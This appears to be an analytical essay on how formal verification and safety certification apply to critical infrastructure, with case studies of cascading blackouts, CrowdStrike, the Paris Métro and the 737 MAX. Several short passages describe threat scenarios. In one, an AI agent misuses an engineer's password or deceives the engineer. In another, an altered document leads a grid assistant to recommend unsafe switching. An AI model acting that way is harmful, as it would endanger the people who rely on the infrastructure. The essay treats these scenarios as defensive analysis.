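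HACMS has gaps of this kind too. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack on drones that threatens both the HACMS approach and a runtime monitor used on its own. Mistakes can also occur in code that a proof doesn't cover or in the proof's assumptions. Researchers who tested compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Fisher and colleagues note that the CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. In six years of computing time on CompCert, the testers found none of the errors in its verified core that they had found in every other compiler. The proof worked very well where it applied, so the obvious places to attack were the unverified code and the hardware model.

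Attackers may not need a software bug. DARPA mentions Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by China that gained access to American telecommunications and utilities. It used tools already on its victims' networks, which made its activity look normal. An AI agent could do the same with an engineer's password, or could trick the engineer into sending the order. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. The helicopter withstood a camera that arrived with malware because the camera had so few permissions. The proofs would not have protected it from a malicious chip in the flight computer, because they assumed that the hardware was sound.

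Old equipment is the slowest of these problems to fix. Suppose operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) lasts 20 years and a utility replaces a twentieth of it each year. Even if the utility buys only verified equipment from January 2027, half of the old equipment will still be running in 2037. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the December test, Haigh advised taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them properly, and dealing with vulnerabilities within hours. This is easier to do with an old payroll server than with the controller of a pump that has to run all night.

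A verified firewall in front of the old controller would be much quicker to install than a new controller, but it would protect only against attacks that arrive over the connection it guards. In the helicopter test, the virus on the USB stick did no serious harm because the engineers had rebuilt the computer it attacked. If a technician plugged the same stick into an old pump controller, a firewall on the internet connection would not stop the virus.

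Organisations can also be slow to adopt defences that already exist. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues warn that cost and the difficulty of fitting a new defence into existing systems can delay its adoption even when it works. In the same paper, more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked work on AI security by importance, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. However, the experts were thinking mainly of proofs that an AI can't take certain dangerous actions, rather than proofs about equipment such as pumps.

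Partial hardening helps less than one might expect. Suppose a water company has 20 ways in, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of getting through at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the company closes half of them with verified components, the chance falls only to 65%. It has to close 18 to reduce the chance to 19%. If better AI raises the chance for each way in to 30%, the attacker succeeds 97% of the time with ten left open and 51% with two. These figures are invented, and real weaknesses aren't independent, since one stolen password may give access through several of them. But the example shows why closing half the ways in does little against a very capable attacker.

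It would therefore make sense to start with a point that every attack has to pass through, often the physical equipment itself. A verified limit on a chemical pump could stop it from adding more than a safe amount of chlorine to the water, whether the order came from a hacker, a disloyal employee or an AI that made a mistake. The limit would work like the helicopter's geofence, and an operator could install it without replacing everything else. Such limits work best when one machine could do the harm by itself. An attacker who controlled 200 substations could still cause a blackout by giving each one an order that would be safe on its own.

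## Can a critical sector be fenced off from the systems it depends on?

A regulator can keep unverified AI out of a power grid's control room, but the grid will still depend on data centres, software suppliers, weather forecasts and its own customers. Five large failures between 2003 and 2025 spread well beyond the place where they began. Verified AI in the control room might have stopped two of them, but so might simpler automation. Separating critical systems from the rest can still limit the damage if engineers know what passes between them. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers combine proofs about separate systems, but somebody first has to write down what each system needs from the others.

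### Four kinds of dependence

In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) distinguish four ways one infrastructure can depend on another. Any of them can link a verified system to an unverified AI.

Physical dependence means that one system needs something material that another produces. In an example from Rinaldi and colleagues, a railway carries coal to a power station, which supplies electricity to the railway. AI can create the same circular dependence. A verified grid controller could lose power during the blackout it is meant to prevent if it runs in a data centre that buys electricity from the same grid.

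Cyber dependence means that one system needs information from another system. A verified controller might take its forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand from an unverified model. If the forecast is 3,000 MW too low, the controller will schedule too few power stations, even though it follows all its rules.

Geographic dependence means that one local event can hit several systems. Damage to a bridge, for example, could cut both the power line and the fibre-optic cable it carries. A fire at one data centre could stop both a hospital's diagnostic AI and a bank's fraud detection, although neither needs the other. CIPedia's *Geographical Dependency*, an entry in an online glossary, records the objection that this is really a shared cause rather than a dependence. The objection seems right, and it affects the remedy, because a second site would help but a barrier between the hospital and the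 bank would not.

Logical dependence covers everything else, which mostly means human decisions. Cheap petrol, for example, leads more people to drive on holiday, which fills the roads. Suppose a popular AI assistant advises 500,000 drivers to charge their cars at 1 a.m., when electricity is cheapest. At 7 kW each, they would add 3,500 MW of demand almost at once, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. The assistant has no connection to the grid, and its advice to each driver is good. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts rarely assess logical dependence and tend to class it as "human factors".

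A ban on unverified AI in the control room might also cover the demand forecast, but it could hardly cover what an AI assistant tells car owners.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, argue that frontier AI adds connections that the older categories don't fully capture. For example, several operators may use the same model, so one compromised update reaches all of them. Their main example is a grid assistant much like California's Genie. An attacker alters a document that the assistant reads, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which makes the mistake harder to contain. The scenario is believable, but there is little evidence behind it. Only 23 of the review's 226 sources bear on how AI failures spread between systems,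 while 157 bear on new abilities to attack or defend.

### How two networks can bring each other down

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published the best-known mathematical model of such spreading. It appeared in the journal Nature in 2010. The model has two networks, for example power stations joined by lines and control computers joined by data cables. Each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs that power station for electricity. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still has a path to the largest working cluster in its own network. A failure then unfolds like this:

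1. A storm knocks out a random share of the power stations.
2. Some of the remaining stations lose their path to the largest cluster, so they stop as well.
3. The computers that relied on the stopped stations lose power.
4. Other computers lose their path to the largest cluster of computers, and stop.
5. The stations that those computers controlled stop too, which may cut off more stations. The process repeats until a round causes no new failures.

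Let p be the share of stations that survive the storm, k the average number of links per station, and S the share of all stations that still work at the end. For a single network whose links are random, S satisfies

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of a station's links leads into the working cluster. With two networks, a station needs such a link and so does its computer, so the bracket appears twice:

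S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The square changes how the system fails. When S is small, the right-hand side of the single-network formula is about pkS, so a small cluster can survive as long as pk is above 1. As p falls towards 1/k, the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing. For two networks, the right-hand side is about pk²S², which is much less than S when S is small, so a small cluster can't survive. The system either keeps a large cluster or collapses completely, and it collapses when p drops below about 2.4554/k.

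With an average of four links per station, a single network falls apart after losing 75% of its stations, but the linked pair collapses after losing only 39%. At that point, the share of stations still working drops from about 31% to zero. An operator would get little warning, because in simulations close to the threshold, the damage barely grows for many rounds and then suddenly spreads to all the remaining stations.

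Partial independence helps a lot. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review of this work, describes networks in which only some nodes need a partner, perhaps because the rest have emergency generators. The collapse is still sudden when 80% of the nodes in each network depend on the other, but at 10% it is gradual, as in a single network. If real infrastructure behaved like this, a fence with a few gaps would protect a sector almost as well as a complete one.

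### Do real grids behave like this?

When a power line fails, its power moves to every parallel route at once, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) tested how much this matters by simulating failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. It compared the share of generators that a failure cut off, which a network diagram can show, with the size of the blackout. The correlation was 0.48 overall, and only 0.21 for random failures. Many failures that cut off less than a tenth of the generators caused very large blackouts.

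Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, go further and dispute that links between networks are harmful. They joined a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communication network, disabled 5% of the nodes at random, and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link. In a version of Buldyrev's model, more links always made things worse. In two more realistic models, more links always made the grid more robust, because a control centre could detect an overloaded line and reduce demand before the line failed. Links did harm in only one other realistic model, where a power node shut down as soon as its communication link failed.

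A third result, from *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), is that a moderate number of links works best. Links let a network pass its excess load to its neighbours, but too many let the neighbours pass their overloads back. Korkali and colleagues found no such optimum in their own models.

All of this evidence comes from simulations. I find Korkali's models more convincing for power grids because they include both the physics of the grid and the benefits of linking it to other systems.

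If this is right, a fence should be designed around what happens when a connection fails. A pump should be connected to an AI controller only if it can keep running safely without the controller.

### Five failures that spread

| Event | Where it began | Scale | Would verified AI in the control room have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Power lines touching trees in Ohio, while a bug silenced a utility's alarms | About 50 million people | Possibly |
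| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A stolen password for an office network | A pipeline carrying about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel, shut for five days | No |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million computers | No |
| Virginia data centres, July 2024 | A fault on one transmission line | 1,500 MW of demand lost | Probably not |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Rising voltage in Spain | All of mainland Spain and Portugal | Possibly |

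In 2003, an Ohio utility's alarm program got stuck when two parts of it tried to change the same data at the same time. The operators didn't realise for more than an hour that their alarms had stopped. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off, which overloaded other lines until the failure spread across eight US states and Ontario. Investigators concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout. A verified controller might have made that cut, but only with correct readings, and the regional coordinator's model of the grid was out of action for much of the afternoon. A proof that the alarm program could never get stuck would have dealt with the bug without any AI.

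At Colonial Pipeline, criminals used an old account to get into the company's office computers and encrypt data there. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down because it couldn't tell how far the attack had spread. This was a logical dependence, because the attack stopped the fuel through a manager's decision. Panic buying, another logical dependence, then emptied petrol stations. Verified AI running the pumps would have stopped along with everything else. But managers might have been confident enough to keep pumping if they'd had a proof that nothing in the office network could reach the pumps, like the one that separated the helicopter's camera from its flight controls.

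The CrowdStrike failure involved no attacker. The company's security software ran deep inside Windows, and an update made it look for a 21st item in a list of 20. The computers crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres had lost computers. A proof of memory safety like the quadcopter's would have ruled out this kind of error, but only if it covered the security software, which the customers had installed to protect themselves.

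### When the data centres left

In Virginia, a problem on the grid disrupted data centres, which then disrupted the grid in turn. Equipment on a 230,000-volt line failed, and the line's protection system repeatedly tried to switch the line back on. Voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Equipment at many data centres counted the dips and switched the sites to backup power after three within a minute. Bauer (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

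The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The American Public Power Association reports that grid operators hadn't anticipated the loss. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that planners had prepared for power stations to fail suddenly, but not for the loss of customer demand on this scale. Such a loss raises both frequency and voltage.

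The grid survived, so this was a near miss. A verified controller could have helped bring the voltage down afterwards, but it couldn't have kept the data centres connected. Its world model would probably also have left out such a disconnection, because the people who write world models for grids hadn't expected one.

Similar events have followed. Power Magazine reports that NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW from data centres in 2025, and attributes them to designs that companies copied across sites, which makes the sites disconnect together. Because data centres also run frontier systems, an AI that no utility has installed can disturb the grid through its electricity use, even if its software is working perfectly.

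### What the final report on Iberia says

Dalrymple made his case for a verified grid controller while investigators were still studying the Iberian blackout. The final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, allows a better test of his case. It attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors.

Voltage tends to rise on lines that carry little power. That day, operators had calmed oscillations in the grid with measures that also reduced the flow on some lines. Many renewable plants were running in a mode that didn't respond to voltage, and some conventional plants did less to hold voltage down than the rules required. At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 MW of generation in Granada. It lost another 1,655 MW within 20 seconds, mostly in the south-west. These plants had been helping to keep voltage down, so each loss pushed it up further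 and made more plants disconnect.

The automatic emergency plan cut demand, which helps when there is too little power but couldn't stop a cascade driven by rising voltage. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost a total of 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power fully, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

One detail supports Dalrymple. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but operators switched them on by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary of the findings for journalists, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. An automatic controller could have acted much faster.

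His case is also weaker because many plants had protection settings that differed from the official requirements. A proof that relied on the official settings would have rested on a false assumption, as with the reservoir's rusty valve. The controller might still have prevented the blackout, but nobody could have guaranteed it. ENTSO-E also thinks the remedies can be deployed with existing technology, and a reactor that switches on automatically at a set voltage doesn't need AI.

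Separation did work at the French border that day. The lines between Spain and France disconnected at 12:33:21, and the rest of Europe saw no significant disturbance. Portugal, on the Spanish side of the break, had lost no power stations before 12:33:18 but lost all power seconds later.

### When every part works as designed

Unlike the failures described so far, the flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened without anything breaking or anyone making a mistake. US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

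According to US regulators, a fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts, but their programs avoided holding much for long, so they quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the market's volume, so the fund's program sold faster, which pushed prices down further.

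The selling program and the programs that avoided large holdings all met their specifications, and an engineer could have proved each of them correct. Some people dispute how much the fund's sale mattered, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders. But the feedback between the programs could have arisen without a bug or a crime. Prices steadied after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds.

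### Where should the boundary go?

The usual way to draw a boundary is by sector. The US list of critical infrastructure, from 2013, has 16 sectors, and the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities has 11. Both include energy, transport, health, finance, water and food. The American list also includes chemicals, dams and defence manufacturing, while the European one includes space. A separate EU directive on cybersecurity covers more, including chemicals and firms that manage other companies' security.

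Listing more sectors would have done little about these failures, because most of the organisations involved already belonged to a listed sector. The problems lay in smaller things, such as trees, an old account, a routine update and the counters in backup power supplies. Household solar panels also contributed in Spain, where ENTSO-E found that generators of less than 1 MW had disconnected as the voltage rose.

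A company in one critical sector also isn't necessarily bound by the rules of another sector it affects. After the Virginia event, Bauer listed as an open question whether large electricity users should have to register with NERC. Data centres could already disturb the grid, but its reliability standards mostly applied to other companies.

A boundary could instead depend on what a system does. The EU AI Act does this in part by treating AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. But its preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so an AI version of CrowdStrike's product would probably fall outside that category.

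Drawing the boundary by consequence would work better for physical equipment. For example, a regulator could demand a proof from the owner of any automatic system that might add or remove more than 500 MW within a minute, whatever sector the owner is in. The proof would only have to cover that behaviour, so a data centre would have to show how it responds to dips in voltage but not that its chatbots are harmless.

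The rule would have to count small devices together when they share software or settings. A household solar inverter might supply 5 kW, far below the limit, but 300,000 of them with the same setting could together remove 1,500 MW. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of shared weakness from a failure that spreads from one service to another. A fence can interrupt the spread, but it can't help much when every fenced-off sector already contains the same faulty part. That is also the worry about a few companies supplying most of the AI that banks use.

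Consequences are hard to know in advance, though. Nobody had told the grid's operators that so many data centres would switch to backup power after a third voltage disturbance. If the rule covered advice as well as equipment, the assistant that tells drivers to charge their cars at 1 a.m. would need a proof, and so would almost every other widely used frontier system.

Limiting the consequence at the charger is easier. British rules already require new home chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before starting. If all 500,000 cars had such chargers, the extra 3,500 MW would arrive at about 350 MW a minute, and nobody would have to verify the assistant. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI inside infrastructure, which they call bounded deployment: limiting what the AI may do, what it connects to and how much harm a mistake could cause.

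### Combining guarantees

Suppose the grid, the data centres and the water company each have their own proofs. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to check whether these combine into a proof about the whole system. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) explains that each part gets a contract with an assumption A about what it receives and a guarantee G about what it delivers whenever A holds.

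The Virginia event makes a good example, with simplified contracts and an invented limit for the grid:

- The data centres assume that voltage dips at most twice in any minute. They guarantee to stay connected.
- The grid assumes that no more than 500 MW of demand disappears at once. It guarantees to keep voltage and frequency within their limits.

The third dip made the data centres' assumption false, so they could disconnect without breaking their contract. Their disconnection made the grid's assumption false, so a blackout wouldn't have broken the grid's contract either. Because an if-then promise can't be broken when the "if" part is false, both proofs could have been valid during a blackout.

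Comparing the contracts beforehand would have exposed the problem. The data centres needed a guarantee of no more than two dips a minute, but the line's protection could cause more. Engineers could then have changed how often the protection tried to reconnect the line, or how many dips the data centres would tolerate.

The general rule for combining two contracts, (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), gives the pair a contract of its own:

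- Its guarantee is (G₁ or not A₁) and (G₂ or not A₂).
- Its assumption is (A₁ and A₂), or (A₁ and not G₁), or (A₂ and not G₂).

The guarantee means that each part either delivers what it promised or didn't get what it needed. The last two cases in the assumption describe a part that breaks its own contract, which a correctly verified part won't do, so only A₁ and A₂ remain. If the first part's guarantee supplies everything the second part needs, A₂ follows from A₁, and the pair needs only A₁ from outside. For example, if the grid guarantees steady power and the water company's pumps assume nothing else, the two together need only what the grid needs.

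The grid and the data centres depend on each other, so this shortcut doesn't work for them. If each side's guarantee assumes the other's, both may hold forever, but both may also fail together without either side breaking its contract. Engineers can avoid this circularity by proving safety one moment at a time, as in the reservoir proof. Both sides start in a safe state, and each is guaranteed to work for the next second as long as the other has worked so far, so neither can be the first to fail. But an outside event such as a storm can still break an assumption, which is how the cascade starts in Buldyrev's model.

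Contracts also make it easier to replace parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that engineers who update an AI component may not need to verify the whole system again if they can show that the new component meets the same contracts. This would help a bank whose supplier changes a model overnight, although somebody would still have to check the new model.

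If nobody can prove that a part will always keep its contract, the contract can instead state the probability that it will. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes this for AI agents built on language models. A simple way to combine such contracts is to add up the probabilities of failure. If 50 parts each have a 99.9% chance of keeping their contract, the chance that all 50 do is at least 95%, even if their failures are related. A national grid has thousands of parts, so each would have to be far more reliable than 99.9% to give the same overall guarantee.

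None of this checks whether the contracts describe the right things. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent whose recorded payments stay within budget while the service it pays charges extra fees that the record doesn't show.

Contracts also need known parties. The fund's selling program in 2010 treated heavy trading as a sign of many willing buyers, but none of the other traders had guaranteed that, and the traders in a market change from second to second. The exchange's five-second pause worked because it applied to everyone who traded there, and the exchange didn't need to know how their programs worked.

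## What did safety certification do to aviation, railway and nuclear software?

Safety certification has helped make the critical software in aircraft and trains extremely reliable, but it has had little effect on ordinary software. Aviation has held critical software to stricter rules than harmless software since the 1980s, and most commercial programmers have never had to follow those rules. This approach also depends on correctly judging how much harm each program could do. Boeing misjudged this on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died. Machine learning is hard to certify under the strict rules, so regulators have mostly limited it to jobs where a person or a conventional system can catch its mistakes.

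### One aircraft, two tiers

An assurance level sets how much evidence a piece of software needs, according to the harm its failure could do. For aircraft, the usual standard is DO-178C. Before applying it, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, in which they list what each system does, ask what would happen if it failed or did the wrong thing, and grade the worst result.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check |
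|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, e.g. loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous, e.g. serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major, e.g. a much heavier workload for the pilots | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor, e.g. a small change to the flight plan | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper from about 2013, lists 63 objectives for Level C but the same numbers as Rapita for Levels A, B and D. An objective is something the developer has to demonstrate, for example that the finished code meets its requirements.

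An airliner's flight-control computer moves the control surfaces, so a serious error could crash the aircraft, and its software must meet all 71 objectives. A failure in the entertainment system would only leave passengers without entertainment, so its software is Level E and the developer can write it much like a phone app.

Much of the difference between the upper levels is in testing. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software permits reverse thrust only if the wheels carry weight, the wheels are turning and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and one with each of them false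 in turn. Ten such conditions need 11 tests instead of 1,024. These tests would not reveal that the programmers had left out a condition the software should check.

The entertainment system can stay at Level E only if it can't affect the flight controls. Its moving map needs the aircraft's position, so engineers might send it over a one-way link. If the entertainment and flight-control software shared a processor with nothing to separate them, both would have to meet Level A.

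Engineers also have to consider hazards outside the software. In 1998 a fire brought down Swissair Flight 111 off Nova Scotia and killed all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators found that an electrical fault in an entertainment system cable had probably played a part in starting the fire, though they couldn't establish that this fault came first. No objective in DO-178C would have helped, because the danger was in the wiring.

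Rapita Systems' table also pairs Level A with a failure rate of at most one in a billion, which aviation authorities count per flight hour. That target applies to the aircraft system as a whole, and nobody could confirm it by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. DO-178C therefore grades how carefully people developed the software and doesn't assign it a probability of failure. In this respect, a Level A approval is weaker than the quantitative guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI.

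### Where standards ask for proofs

Aviation has never required mathematical proof. Under the previous standard, DO-178B, formal methods were only an "alternate method", and applicants had to convince the authority on their own that a proof was good enough, according to HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). The committee that revised the standard wanted to improve it "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012). The DO-333 supplement now sets out how a proof can count towards the objectives. Developers who prove that a piece of code meets its detailed requirements can do less testing, according to AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*.

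In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller show what such evidence might look like for a two-channel flight guidance system. They use theorem proving, model checking (a search through all the states a model can reach) and abstract interpretation, which calculates ranges that a program's values can't leave, much like bound propagation in a neural network. They offer these as illustrations, not as a complete certification.

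The railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 has since replaced, uses safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 4, the strictest, covers functions such as preventing two trains from occupying the same stretch of track. Nuclear standards sort functions into categories A, B and C. Category A covers functions that play the main part in preventing an accident, such as shutting down the reactor.

| Field and standard | Strictest tier | Status of formal methods there |
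|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, DO-178C | Level A | Optional, but can replace some testing |
| Railways, EN 50128 | SIL 4 | "Highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4 |
| Nuclear, IEC 60880 | Category A | Optional, though a regulator may demand them |
| Smartcards and other secure products, Common Criteria | Level 7 | Required in the top levels |

If a technique is "highly recommended", a developer who doesn't use it has to justify the alternative. A nuclear regulator can be stricter than the standard. Around 1990, Canada's regulator was not satisfied with the software for shutting down the reactors at Darlington, in Ontario. It let the plant start only after the utility had compared the code with mathematical tables of what the code should do. The regulator still wanted the software redesigned later for easier maintenance.

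The good record of aircraft software mostly reflects reviews, testing and independent checks. The best evidence about proofs comes from the Paris Métro.

### Line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 with no drivers. Its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method, which starts from a specification written in logic and set theory. They add detail in steps until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. For example, the specification might require the emergency brake to come on whenever a train exceeds its safe speed. A later version would calculate that speed from the slope of the track and the distance to the train ahead. Each step produces proof obligations, which are small theorems showing that the more detailed version still meets the earlier one's requirements.

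In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report that the software for Line 14 took 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. They say that after the engineers finished the proof, nobody found a bug in that software during testing or in more than 20 years of service. Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, the company behind the main tool for the B method, so they have an interest in the method's success, but a single known bug would refute their claim.

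Most of the proof was automatic. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Line 14 had 27,800 proof obligations, and people had to guide the proof of only 8.1% of them. Those 2,250 or so theorems took 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 theorems per person per working day. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) reports that the tool automatically proved 97% of the obligations for a later shuttle at Roissy airport, which had 158,000 lines of Ada. More than half of the labour went into the abstract model, which states what the software should do, and roughly a quarter went into proof.

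Siemens adapted the Line 14 product for many other metros, and around 100 lines use an Alstom control system that relies on the B method, according to *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024). But these systems are only partly verified. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical automatic train pilot with about 100,000 lines of B and another 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that aren't critical.

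The proofs also assume things about the track, such as that two signals are at least a certain distance apart. In San Juan, Puerto Rico, engineers had to check about 300 such properties of the real network. Their proof tool ran out of memory on about 80 of them, so people checked these by hand for about a month and found places where the network didn't match the assumptions. A different tool later found exactly the same faults in a few minutes, according to *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. Railways are well placed to keep their world model accurate, because people can measure track and a program can then check the measurements.

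A metro is also an unusually good candidate for proofs because a train in trouble can usually stop. An aircraft has no such simple backup, so success on Line 14 doesn't show that proofs would work as well in aviation.

### What strictness costs

Neutral figures for the cost of certifying aircraft software are hard to find. Consultants who sell advice on the subject estimate that certified software costs from about a quarter more than ordinary software to more than twice as much. The developers of seL4, the verified kernel that protected DARPA's helicopter, put its cost at under $400 per line, while the rule of thumb for conventional software at a similarly high security grade is about $1,000 per line. A proof can therefore cost less than other kinds of evidence, at least for a small program written by experts.

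Verification can also improve performance. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, report that the verified compiler CompCert improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%. Aircraft makers often turn off a compiler's optimisations because they make the machine code harder to check against the source. A proof that the compiler preserves the program's meaning makes it safer to turn some of them back on.

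In nuclear power, the larger cost has been delay. Many American reactors kept analogue protection equipment from the 1970s for decades, partly because utilities expected digital replacements to face long and unpredictable reviews. Oconee, in South Carolina, became the first US plant with a fully digital protection system only in 2011. The owner of Diablo Canyon, in California, applied for one in 2011 and got approval in December 2016, by which time it had announced that it would close the plant. (The state later kept it open.)

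Old analogue equipment is simple, engineers know how it fails, and nobody can hack it over a network. But its parts wear out, replacements become scarce, and it can't test itself continuously as a digital system can. A rule that only verified AI may run a grid could also keep older equipment in use. If the proof took ten years, the grid would keep its existing controls for that time, and it would be worse off only if the AI was better.

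### Why ordinary software didn't follow

Some aviation practices did spread to software outside aviation. The best example is SQLite, a small database on nearly every smartphone. Its developers adopted the Level A testing rule described above after working with an avionics company, although no phone maker required it.

Formal methods have also reached commercial software, mostly from universities rather than aviation. Bernardi and colleagues describe how engineers at Amazon used them to find a bug in a large database that design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed. Proofs also gave the engineers the confidence to try bolder designs. Another team found a bug in the sorting routines of Python and Java, two of the most widely used programming languages.

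These are exceptions. In Lecomte and colleagues' experience, companies adopt formal methods only if a standard requires them, a customer requires them, or they make a process about ten times faster. The need for them in smartcards shrank when the Common Criteria stopped requiring them at one of its levels. Metro operators in Paris and New York asked for proofs. Formal methods also let a computer check track data in minutes, a job that once took people about six months.

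A project with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics lacked these incentives, and its technology never found a market. The researchers used the B method's successor to design a chip, and the result passed the usual tests. But the work required tens of refinement steps, up to 190 rounds of revision and the company's best specialists.

Staffing is a smaller obstacle than it seems. On the metro projects, one expert and a team of ordinary software engineers were usually enough, after introductory courses and a few months of close support. However, Bernardi and colleagues say that most of their students don't see why a mathematical approach is worth the trouble.

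The larger obstacle is that companies that save money on quality often don't pay for the failures. CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the estimated $5.4 billion that its faulty update cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Commercial software also changes constantly. A metro operator can keep the same braking software for years, while a web company may release several versions in a day and would have to update its proofs each time.

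Even companies that bear their own losses can neglect cheap precautions. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $440 million in 45 minutes after an update accidentally activated old code left in its system. Under DO-178C, developers remove code that serves no purpose and show that deliberately disabled code can't start by accident. Knight could have done the same without formal proofs, but no regulator or customer required it to.

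### How the boundary failed on the 737 MAX

Until 2018 the strict tier had an excellent record. Holloway wrote that no fatal accident to a commercial aircraft had been attributed to a software error. Rushby agreed in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that no serious incident had been traced to faulty software, but added that some had been traced to faulty requirements, which DO-178C doesn't cover.

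The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could act again after the pilots had corrected it.

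Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds, and it kept this classification after making MCAS more powerful. American accident investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

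The classification was so damaging because other protections depended on it. The "major" grade allowed Boeing to use one sensor, whereas a higher grade would have required a second, because aircraft designers must not let a single fault cause a catastrophe.

More rigorous software development wouldn't have helped, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. An engineer could have proved that it always pushed the nose down when the sensor reported too high an angle. One can even argue that the record of no fatal accidents from software errors still stands despite the deaths of 346 people, which shows how little that record measures. Holloway had pointed out that the whole argument for DO-178C depends on assigning the right level and having the right requirements. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) called this reliance on a separate safety process "foundational".

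Trying to prove that the whole aircraft was safe might have revealed the mistake. If the specification had required that no single sensor fault leave the pilots unable to keep the nose up, a verifier could have found a counterexample in which a sensor stuck and the tail kept moving. But the world model would have needed to include the stuck sensor and pilots who reacted more slowly than Boeing expected, a combination that Boeing's own analysis had underestimated.

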